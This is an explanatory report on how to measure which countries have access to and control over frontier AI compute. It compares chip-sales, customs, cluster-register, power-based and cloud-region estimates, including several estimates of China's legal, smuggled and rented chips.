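# Measuring national access to and control over frontier AI and compute

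## What access and control mean, and why they are measured

Frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date, require very large numbers of specialised processors to make and run. Governments have come to treat these AI chips, the data centers that house them and the models as a strategic resource, and researchers publish estimates of how much each country has. Public data support rough answers about where the computing capacity, usually called compute, is located, but much weaker answers about who could use it and despite whose objections.

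A country can host many AI chips without controlling them. Imagine a country with data centers in several cities, full of modern AI chips, that a foreign company runs and can switch off from its headquarters. A second country has only a few thousand chips, all held by its security service. A table of chips per country puts the first far ahead, but in a crisis its government might be unable to run a single job on those chips, while the second country's security service can repurpose all of its own overnight. Situations like the first country's are common. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 48% of them by investment value.

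### Access and control

Access means the ability to use a capability on terms that somebody else may set or withdraw. A startup in Nairobi that rents chips by the hour from Amazon has access. Control means the ability to decide who can use a capability and for what. Amazon has a good deal of control over those chips, and the US government has some too, because it can give Amazon legal orders.

Writers easily slip from describing where compute is hosted to describing who controls it. An essay from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University says the United States controls 75% of global AI compute and China 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same figures for a narrower measure, the share of AI supercomputer performance located in each country. It adds that location does not necessarily determine who uses the machines, since many of them are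 used remotely.

A state can hold legal title to AI systems without controlling them, though title helps. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a technical tutorial, separates legal sovereignty (who formally owns the data, models and software) from operational sovereignty, which depends on seeing what the systems are doing, having authority over them, and being able to carry out decisions reliably across computers, networks and power supply. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, find a precedent in oil. In the 1970s, new contracts gave oil-producing countries better formal terms of ownership than the old concessions had, but the countries still had little ability to inspect what the companies did, so their authority could remain token.

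Richardson and colleagues explain that several governments can claim jurisdiction, the legal right to give orders, over the same data center: the state where it stands, the state where its operator is headquartered, and the state whose residents' data it stores. Whether any of these claims amounts to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation, and existing treaties.

Control over AI is therefore split among different parties. CSET calls the usual result "partial sovereignty" and gives India as one example. Indian developers train models for Indian languages, but the country's AI industry still depends on Nvidia and AMD chips and on American cloud companies. Whether India controls its AI depends on which layer is meant and whom the control is meant to hold against.

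### Two questions, and why the second matters

A country's access and control can be measured against other countries or within its own borders. The first measure covers whether foreigners could cut the country off from frontier AI and compute, and whether it could cut them off. The second covers who inside the country can command what it has, which might be the president, the army, a security service, three companies, or any citizen with a credit card.

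Political theory already has terms close to these, though they fit only loosely. Yew and colleagues borrow two from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside actors from authority within a territory, and domestic sovereignty is how a state organises public authority and how effectively it can exercise control. Westphalian sovereignty covers only half of the international question, because some countries can also deny compute to others. Domestic sovereignty can be equally strong in a state that spreads authority over courts, a parliament and several ministries and in one that puts it all in one office, and the difference between them may matter a great deal for AI.

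*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why access and control matter. People trying to seize a state have always needed soldiers to hold the streets, officials to keep the ministries running, and specialists to plan and to intercept messages. Those people can refuse, leak or desert, so the need to win them over is one of the protections a government has. The paper argues that this protection would weaken if a few people had exclusive access to advanced AI, because AI systems could do much of the work and they would need fewer human collaborators. Its main assumption is that AI will become good enough to replace skilled people in tasks such as military planning and cyber operations, and will obey whoever controls it. That is a forecast about future systems, and readers who doubt it have reason to give the argument less weight.

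This argument changes what one would want to measure. A group planning a coup needs much more compute than its domestic opponents, but not more than the United States. The share of compute held by the few largest holders is therefore a better indicator of coup risk than the national total, which is almost no guide to it. Dependence on foreign suppliers weakens a country internationally but may protect its government from a coup, because no domestic group has exclusive access if citizens, opposition parties and journalists can rent foreign compute or use foreign models. Replacing those suppliers with one national facility could strengthen the country's international position while increasing the risk of a coup.

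### The chain from chip to user

Between a chip and a person who gets something done with AI lie several links, and different parties can block use at each.

| Link | Who can block use | How |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The designer or manufacturer; a government that licenses exports | Declines to sell, or refuses the licence |
| Data center | The operator; the state where it stands; the electricity supplier | Shuts machines down or locks users out; closes or seizes the site; cuts the power |
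| Cloud service | The provider; the government whose law binds it | Closes the customer's account, or orders the provider to close it |
| Model | The developer, if it keeps the model on its own servers | Withdraws the service, bars a user, or has the model refuse certain requests |
| User | The user's own employer, ministry or state | Withholds accounts, or bans the service |

Ways of blocking access differ in speed and reach. The US government is the main party that can block the supply of chips, through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out, with some exceptions, a licence requirement for sending the most powerful class of chips to any destination, and for transfers within a country as well as across borders.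 Refusing a licence stops new shipments, but chips already installed keep running, so this kind of control takes effect over months and years.

A cloud provider can act much faster. Yew and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the world cloud market. These companies can cut off a client's services even if they sold that client a "sovereign" cloud, meaning one with promised protection from foreign interference. Yew and colleagues call this power a kind of sovereignty.

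The data center link involves three roles, which one company may or may not combine. The owner holds title to the chips, the operator runs the building, and the user runs its work on the machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes in *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) that most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models. It therefore keeps a second dataset, described in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), on the compute that the leading developers use. A country could look strong in one dataset and weak in the other.

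If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, anyone with enough chips can run the model without further permission. But some dependence remains. CSET describes the Chinese developer Zhipu AI marketing a package of Chinese models and hardware to foreign governments, to run on their own premises. A buyer no longer needs a foreign cloud but still depends on Chinese technology.

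Using AI requires every link in the chain to work, so a party that controls any one link can block someone else's use. Many parties therefore have a veto, but far fewer can direct what the machines do. An American licensing official can keep chips out of a data center in the Gulf but cannot make the chips already there run an American workload. A host government can send police to close the building but may still be unable to log in. Many statements about which country "controls" a stock of compute refer to a veto, so it is worth checking each time whether the country can also direct how the compute is used.

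### Units

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one calculation on numbers that may have fractional parts. Training a model takes a fixed number of operations, so researchers describe a training run by its total FLOP. Running the model, called inference, uses more with every request. Multiplying a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, by the time it runs gives the total FLOP it performs. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their peak speed.

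Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. "8-bit" refers to how much memory each number takes up. Shorter formats let a chip calculate faster but with more rounding error. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

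US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the 2 is there because each such step counts as two operations. An H100 manages about 990 trillion of these steps at 8 bits, and 2 × 990 × 8 gives about 15,800. At 16 bits it runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the TPP comes out the same. That is the point of including the bit length, and it is also why H100e and TPP usually rank chips alike.

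Export controls use more than one TPP threshold, and the thresholds have changed. The 2025 text puts a chip in the top class at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its "performance density" is also high. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the first threshold and almost ten times the second. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes the H100 as exceeding the thresholds by almost ten times, but this is true only of the lower one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has since begun reviewing applications for buyers in China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100's TPP is below that limit.

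The bandwidth condition points to the main weakness of both units. Processing speed usually limits training, but inference is more often limited by memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can fetch the model's weights. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and better memory, so the two are equal in H100e even though, as IFP notes, the H200 is better for inference. The gap also appears in world totals. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

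The choice of number format can also change a comparison between countries. Nvidia's B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, more than the expected doubling, while older Nvidia chips and Huawei's chips can't calculate in 4 bits. In December 2025, IFP estimated that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the American lead over China in chips produced during 2026 would be 21-fold at 8 bits and 49-fold at 4 bits. IFP prefers the 8-bit figure for now because it found little evidence that developers train large models at 4 bits.

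### What makes a proxy good

Nobody can observe control directly from public data, so every measure of it is a proxy, meaning something countable that should correlate with control. A good proxy has to be observable from outside, comparable across countries, and responsive to changes in control.

Chips can be counted fairly well. Epoch AI estimates their number from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. It counts chips that suppliers have delivered, including some that are not yet running. Operators are harder to identify. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects they studied, which accounted for 36% of the investment.

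Countries are also hard to compare because of the units and categories used. Few projects publish chip numbers, so Richardson and colleagues used money invested as a stand-in for capacity, though they acknowledge that construction and equipment cost more in some countries than in others. The results also depend heavily on how projects are weighted: US companies operate 48% of them by value but only 18% by number. Categories can mislead too. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, do not add together public supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions (local groups of data centers through which a provider sells computing), because each gives a different kind of access. A map of cloud regions does not show how many AI chips each one has or what they cost to rent. They point out that a supercomputer's peak speed does not show who may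 use it, which is set out in its access rules.

Most of the available numbers fail on responsiveness. Suppose an American company hands the running of a Norwegian data center to a Norwegian state firm. Control has shifted, but the chip count and location are the same, and only a record of operators would show the change. Suppose instead that the Norwegian parliament passes a law letting the government commandeer the site in an emergency. The operator is then the same too, and one would have to read the statute to find the change. The numbers can also change when control has not. If the American company keeps running the site and doubles its chips, Norway's national total rises, but its government can command no more than it could before.

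## Counting the AI chips inside a country

Almost no government publishes a count of the AI chips on its territory, so researchers estimate the number from records kept for other purposes. Chip companies report revenue to investors, customs offices log shipments, builders announce large clusters (groups of chips that work together on one job), and data centers need power connections. Researchers can estimate a national total in H100-equivalents from each kind of record, but each kind misses different chips.

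### Sales allocated to buyers

Company accounts are the best starting point for the world total, because a handful of designers supply most AI chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates chip sales for Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. AMD, for instance, publishes one revenue figure for everything it sells to data centers, but it has said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Its main AI chip that year, the MI300X, cost between $10,000 and $15,000. Dividing revenue by price gives roughly 330,000 to 500,000 chips. Epoch AI does a fuller version of this calculation for each quarter and chip model, using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain price and product share. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. Epoch AI then converts each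 model's chip count to H100e.

This doesn't work for Amazon, which mostly installs its Trainium chips in its own data centers and rents them out. You et al. instead started from two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi that serve the AI developer Anthropic, where satellite data and company statements point to about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judged that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of 2.5 million, or about 1.7 million H100e. If the two campuses held three quarters of the chips instead, the total would fall to about 1.2 million H100e.

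For Huawei, You and colleagues relied on outside analysts, whose estimates of its 2024 output of the Ascend 910B, then its main AI chip, range from 200,000 to 450,000. For 2025, the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 Ascend chips of all kinds, while You and colleagues settled on about 800,000. They suspect the official figure covers only chips that China made without foreign parts. Their result for 2025 is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000, which seems narrow given that the underlying sources differ fourfold.

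The next step is to assign the sales to countries. This is easiest for China, because some chip models are made only for Chinese customers. The Chinese category in Epoch AI's *AI chip owners* consists largely of Huawei's Ascends and of chips such as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within US export rules. No other country has its own chip models, and the accounts don't show whether a chip that Microsoft buys goes to Iowa or Ireland. Epoch AI treats location as outside the dataset's scope.

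Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running, and these make up a larger share of the total when the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an average wait of three months between delivery and use would leave about a quarter of all delivered compute idle at any moment. But fast growth makes gaps in older data less serious, because chips from the latest two years make up about nine tenths of a stock growing at this rate. Epoch AI's sales figures start in 2022 for Nvidia but only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

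### Customs records and domestic production

Trade statistics are a more direct way to place chips on a map. For any country,

compute supplied = imports + domestic production − exports (including re-exports).

Dividing the dollar values in customs records by a price per H100e gives a quantity, but the records are poor.

AI chips have no customs code of their own, so OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses two broader codes as stand-ins. One covers processor and controller chips, with $304 billion of world imports in 2023, and the other covers a class of computing machines that includes servers, with $35 billion. World Trade Atlas warns that codes this broad cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. Trade data could therefore make a country that assembles laptops look like a major AI power.

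Chips also cross borders inside other products. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) reasons that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about 10%, so its net imports must be about 15% of world production. Yet the country reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of the world's chip imports. Many of the missing chips presumably arrived inside phones, cars and servers, which customs offices file under other codes. Anyone counting AI chips from customs data therefore has to include the server codes and guess how much of each server's value is AI chips.

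Re-export hubs cause the largest errors. A shipment from Taiwan to Hong Kong to Shenzhen appears twice in United Nations data because the UN treats Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories. The count also depends on the date it is taken. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. An H200 counts as one H100e, so including Hong Kong in "China" would add about 600,000 H100e to the country's total.

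Some declarations are also false or incomplete. The American nonprofit C4ADS searched trade records from 2022 to 2025 for particular Nvidia chips by name and found $13.4 million worth moving through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, some high-value shipments had no declared weight or freight cost, and some had suspiciously round values. Known smuggling cases involve billions of dollars, so a search for named chips finds only a tiny part of the trade.

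In October 2026, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI introduced a public explorer they had built from global customs and domestic production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share is so large that errors at re-export hubs can hardly change the ranking at the top. They matter much more for a country like Malaysia, where an unrecorded re-export keeps chips in the national total after they have left the country.

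### Registers of known clusters

A register lists clusters one by one. Epoch AI's register records each cluster's chip type, number of chips, owner, location, power capacity and hardware cost, with notes on how certain the entry is and whether it might duplicate another. Where the number of chips is public, one multiplication converts it to H100e. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses this register for its shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Epoch AI gives the same shares as of May 2025, and only marginal ones for Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing.

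Unlike sales data, a register shows where compute is located. For example, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that Huawei has a large AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

Secrecy is the main weakness of these chip counts. The Federal Reserve (2026), which plotted Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it lacked information. Older registers, such as the Top500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, are less complete still. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) cites an official figure for China's computing power that is more than 6,000 times that of the Chinese machines on the Top500. The article acknowledges that the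 two figures are not directly comparable, but a ranking that misses nearly all of a country's capacity can't be used to count its chips.

### Inference from electrical power

A company can keep quiet about its chips more easily than about its substation. If an analyst knows how much power a site can draw, the number of chips follows from

H100e = (P × u) / (k × w),

where P is the site's power in watts, u is the share of that power in use for AI hardware, w is the power rating of the chips per H100e, and k is the number of watts the whole site needs for each watt of chip power.

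In January 2026, the world's stock exceeded 15 million H100e and required over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Dividing 10 gigawatts by 15 million gives a first value for w of about 667 watts. Nvidia rates the H100 alone at 700 watts, so the 10 gigawatts probably cover the chips and little of the power needed for cooling and the rest of the server. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or nearly 1,300 watts per chip, and adding some cooling brings k to about 2.

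For example, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. How many H100e would that hold?

| Assumption | Site watts per H100e | H100e in 68.4 MW |
|---|---|---|
| World-average chips, ignoring servers and cooling | 667 | 103,000 |
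| World-average chips, k = 2 | 1,333 | 51,000 |
| Only H100s (700 W each), k = 2 | 1,400 | 49,000 |
| Only B200s (1,000 W, 2.5 H100e each), k = 2 | 800 | 86,000 |
| World-average chips, k = 2, half the power in use | 1,333 | 26,000 |

The estimates span a factor of four, even though the site's power is known to three digits. If the 68.4 megawatts covers only the power that reaches the servers, as is common in such leases, cooling is extra and the middle rows rise by about a tenth. The largest uncertainties are the chip model and whether the hall is full. A photograph of the racks or a supplier's invoice could narrow the range a lot, so power works better as a check on a single site than as a way to count a country's chips.

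Another problem with national power figures is that they usually cover every data center. ChinaTalk cites 56 gigawatts of expected capacity in the United States at the end of 2026, but much of that runs websites, payroll systems and film streaming. To estimate the number of AI chips from this figure, one would first need to know the share of capacity used for AI.

### Why China's share is 5%, 10% or 15%

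Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports a third figure for China, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share had been falling and was smaller than that of any one of the top American hyperscalers. Epoch AI's figures for China's share of the world's AI compute are therefore 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the dataset.

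Smuggling explains much of the difference between 5% and 10%, because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of these, discussed below, is about 3% of the world's stock, and adding it brings China to a little over 8%. Customs data can include some of those chips, because a shipment that left Malaysia without a proper export record may still pass through Chinese customs as an import. The remaining gap of about two points could come from smaller Chinese chip designers that the sales data do not track, from the different periods the figures cover (the explorer came out ten months after the ownership figure's cut-off), or from error. Chinese companies also own some chips abroad, which narrows the gap between the two figures.

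The register's 15% is harder to reconcile, because its Chinese entries are supposed to be an undercount. But a register can undercount China's chips and still overstate China's share if it misses a larger fraction of the chips elsewhere. Suppose China has 10% of the world's compute, and a register has found 30% of China's chips but only 20% of everyone else's. China's share of the register is then 3/21, or about 14%. Something like this may have happened, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft spread many of their chips over ordinary cloud data centers that never make the news. The register is also older, and China's share has been shrinking, according to Epoch AI's ownership data.

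The customs explorer and the register nearly agree on the American share, at 72% and 75%. This suggests the order of magnitude is right, but the register's coverage is so uneven that the match could be luck. The customs-based figures are the better guide to where chips physically are, because they are newer and don't depend on anybody announcing a cluster.

### How much compute China has

China's total number of AI chips matters for judging whether US export controls work, and several groups have tried to estimate it. ChinaTalk published two estimates under the title *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, made separately and compared only afterwards. Aqib Zakaria estimated supply by adding up chips that China imported legally, smuggled chips, chips it made itself, and chips its companies rent abroad. Nick Corvino later estimated demand from how many chips China's AI services would need. Both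 arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

Zakaria is most certain about legal imports, which he estimates at about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of that comes from 1.5 million H20s, which count for only 0.15 H100e each, although he considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at running models. Smuggled chips add about 450,000 H100e, and Chinese-made and rented chips make up the remaining 1.9 million or so. He knows least about the smuggled and rented chips. His interval for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e.

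Corvino estimates the chips needed for running models and for training them separately. He estimates that running models for all of China's users, companies and agencies keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users sit idle at night and between requests, so he assumes they are busy 55% of the time, which gives 431,000 installed. For training, he starts from the chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raises them by half because he suspects underreporting, and extrapolates to the other developers. He gets 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, that takes 128,000 H100e. The total is about 558,000 H100e.

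Corvino then divides by 20%, his estimate of the share of all China's chips in use at a given moment, since many are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. This gives a total of 2.8 million. The total would be 1.9 million with 30% and 5.6 million with 10%, a sensitivity he calls dire.

The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes them, because of the 55% and the four months a year. If 20% of all chips are active at a given moment, one should divide only the active chips by 20%. There are about 271,000 of these when the training hours are spread over the whole year, which gives a total of about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's figure. One could defend the original calculation by redefining the 20% as the share of chips that are installed and in regular service, but that is a different quantity from the one he describes, and it would probably be higher.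 The match between the two ChinaTalk numbers is therefore weak evidence for either of them.

A better comparison is with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. Adding the median smuggling estimate brings the total to about 1.9 million, excluding rented chips. ChinaTalk later wrote that in April 2026 it had put rented compute at more than a third of China's total, which would leave at most about 1.9 million of its 2.8 million H100e inside the country. The two estimates agree well but are not independent, because Zakaria took his import figures from Epoch AI and both groups' smuggling models are based on the same earlier model.

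### Smuggled chips

In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Juniewicz estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Juniewicz estimated the number from both ends of the trade. For the export end, she added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, the company in the power example above, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 in its data centers. Nobody has publicly shown that the other 50,000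 went to China. Juniewicz discounted the allegations for errors and for chips that never arrived, then scaled them up for undetected smuggling. Her median assumption is that about 25% of diversion is detected, a rate she based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. These adjustments give an estimate of 530,000 H100e.

The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of grey-market vendors by the volume each one sells. Reporters' accounts suggest there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. With an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors, the result is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

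The published figure is a weighted average of the two simulations, and its interval is narrower than either of theirs. That extra precision is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent. Both simulations use some of the same press investigations and cases, so a cautious reader might prefer an interval closer in width to the original two.

Earlier estimates are lower but well within the range. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with an interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria extended that model to 2025 and got about 380,000 chips in total, compared with Juniewicz's 470,000. The gap is larger in H100e, at 452,000 for Zakaria and 663,000 for Juniewicz, mostly because Juniewicz assumes that smugglers carried more of the newest chips.

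Customs records provide a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion corresponded to about 141,000 H100e, or $17,700 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the median estimate of 660,000. Some of those servers may have held no restricted chips, and mismatches between two countries' trade records often have innocent causes. Many of the chips may also be in the indictments already, so adding the 180,000 to the 660,000 could count them twice.

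### Chips rented abroad

A count of the chips inside China misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad, for example in Malaysia. Such renting has been legal in most cases. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated China's compute at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post. The institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, including 2.8 million rented, with American-designed chips making up about 65% of the 2027 total.

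ChinaTalk's November 2026 model also puts rented compute at about a fifth of China's supply. In clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which can train the most advanced models, the rented share is a third, or about 1.2 million H100e. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total supply, the total is about 6 million, well above the institute's 4.6 million. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative.

| Estimate | Date | What it includes | H100e | Range |
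|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, legal supply | End of 2025 | Legal imports, Chinese-made chips | About 1.2 million (implied) | – |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | End of 2025 | Smuggled chips only | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | 2026 | Legal imports, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, demand side | 2026 | Chips needed for estimated workloads | 2.8 million | 1.9 to 5.6 million, from utilization alone |
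| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | Legal imports, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips | 4.6 million | – |
| ChinaTalk, rented | November 2026 | Rented chips in large clusters | 1.2 million | – |

Growth may explain much of the difference between the earlier and later totals. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, so a year-old figure for China is probably far too low, regardless of its error bars.

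Analysts find the rented chips mainly by identifying a data center's tenants. ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100e of new capacity between January and October 2026 at sites that probably have Chinese tenants, in Johor in southern Malaysia and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne, which operates the two largest, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

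The same chips can therefore appear in several national totals. A count by location assigns the chips in Johor to Malaysia, and a count by ownership assigns them to the buyer's home country, while ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress include them in China's total. Adding up national figures from different sources would count them two or three times.

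## Location, ownership and operation of data centers

The chips in Johor can count as Malaysian or Chinese because several parties, often from different countries, have a stake in the same data center. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index of 185 government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, includes a government cloud in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. A department of the Abu Dhabi government owns the project, and the American company Oracle operates the cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and serves the emirate's government and regulated industries. The data center is Emirati if classified by site, project owner or user, but American if classified by operator or chip supplier.

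More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in the index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those projects include an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, though some of those projects may have undisclosed ones.

### Territory, provider and chip vendor

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides "compute sovereignty" into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips. Its census covers nine public cloud providers, which rent computers on demand to anyone who will pay and together have about 70% of the world market. They are Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and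 Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

The census counts cloud regions. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the main figures. The nine providers had 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, offered AI chips. Twenty-four of the countries had at least one region with chips suited to training models, and the other nine had only chips suited to running them. Brazil was the only South American country on the list and South Africa the only African one.

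The European Union, the United States and China host similar numbers of AI-equipped regions, with 27 in the EU, 26 in the US and 22 in China. However, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*, American companies operate 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. At least 61 of the American-run regions must therefore be outside the United States, and at least 21 of the EU's 27 must have a provider from outside Europe.

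Hawkins and colleagues describe a country as most sovereign at this level if it has data centers on its soil that domestic companies own and run. Only the United States, China and a few European countries meet this standard. But this result depends partly on which nine providers the study covered. None is Japanese or Indian, so neither Japan nor India could have met the standard, however many clouds its own companies ran. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningful capacity.

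Almost every country fails at the third level. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the census, attributes over 95% of the world's AI accelerators to American chip companies and shows domestic suppliers only in the United States and China. The 95% is presumably a share of cloud regions, since the census did not count chips.

### What a cloud region leaves out

A count of regions can mislead if it ignores which chips they offer. An earlier census by the same researchers, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024), covered six providers as of October 2023. China had 27 regions with Nvidia AI chips and the United States had 22, but eight of the American regions offered the H100, then the best chip available, and none of the Chinese ones did. The only other region with H100s was in the Netherlands.

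The newer census has the same weakness. It counts 26 regions in the United States and 22 in China, but Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China 10%. If public cloud compute were split in the same proportion, the average American region would hold about six times as much compute as the average Chinese one.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts, three of them from the large cloud companies, how many chips each region had. None would or could give a number, because the companies treat this information as highly confidential. But the experts did say that some regions have so few AI chips that only a limited number of customers can use them, and that American regions probably have more of any given chip than regions elsewhere.

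The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has adopted the method. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025), set it out for the organisation, which has since automated it. OECD's *AI compute* page explains that a program now queries each provider's API, the interface through which customers' software orders machines. For every availability zone, a subdivision of a region with one or more data centers, it retrieves the types of chip on offer. The OECD sorts the chips into four tiers:

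| Tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train, fine-tune and run models | A100, H100, B300 |
| 2 | Fine-tune and run models | V100, A10 |
| 3 | Run models | T4 |
| 4 | No AI work | Tesla P100 |

The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip, so a zone with a few A100s, a model from 2020, is in the same tier as one full of B300s. The OECD also calculates the share of a country's zones in each tier, which can produce odd results. A country whose only zone is Tier 1 scores 100%, while a country with ten Tier 1 zones and ten in other tiers scores 50%.

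The automated version also doesn't yet cover Oracle or CoreWeave among the seven providers it queries, so the 4,000 Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi would add nothing to the Emirati score. Huawei, which the Oxford census included, is missing for now too, so a lower zone count in the automated version than in the census would not necessarily mean that any chips had been removed.

The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* counts public clouds because small companies, universities and public agencies can all rent from them, and because private clusters and government facilities publish less information. The count is therefore a rough measure of access for ordinary customers, but it does not show what they pay for an hour on a chip or who gets priority when chips run short. A region where one foreign AI company has reserved nearly every chip is counted the same as one where the local university can easily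 rent them.

### Who operates 775 projects abroad

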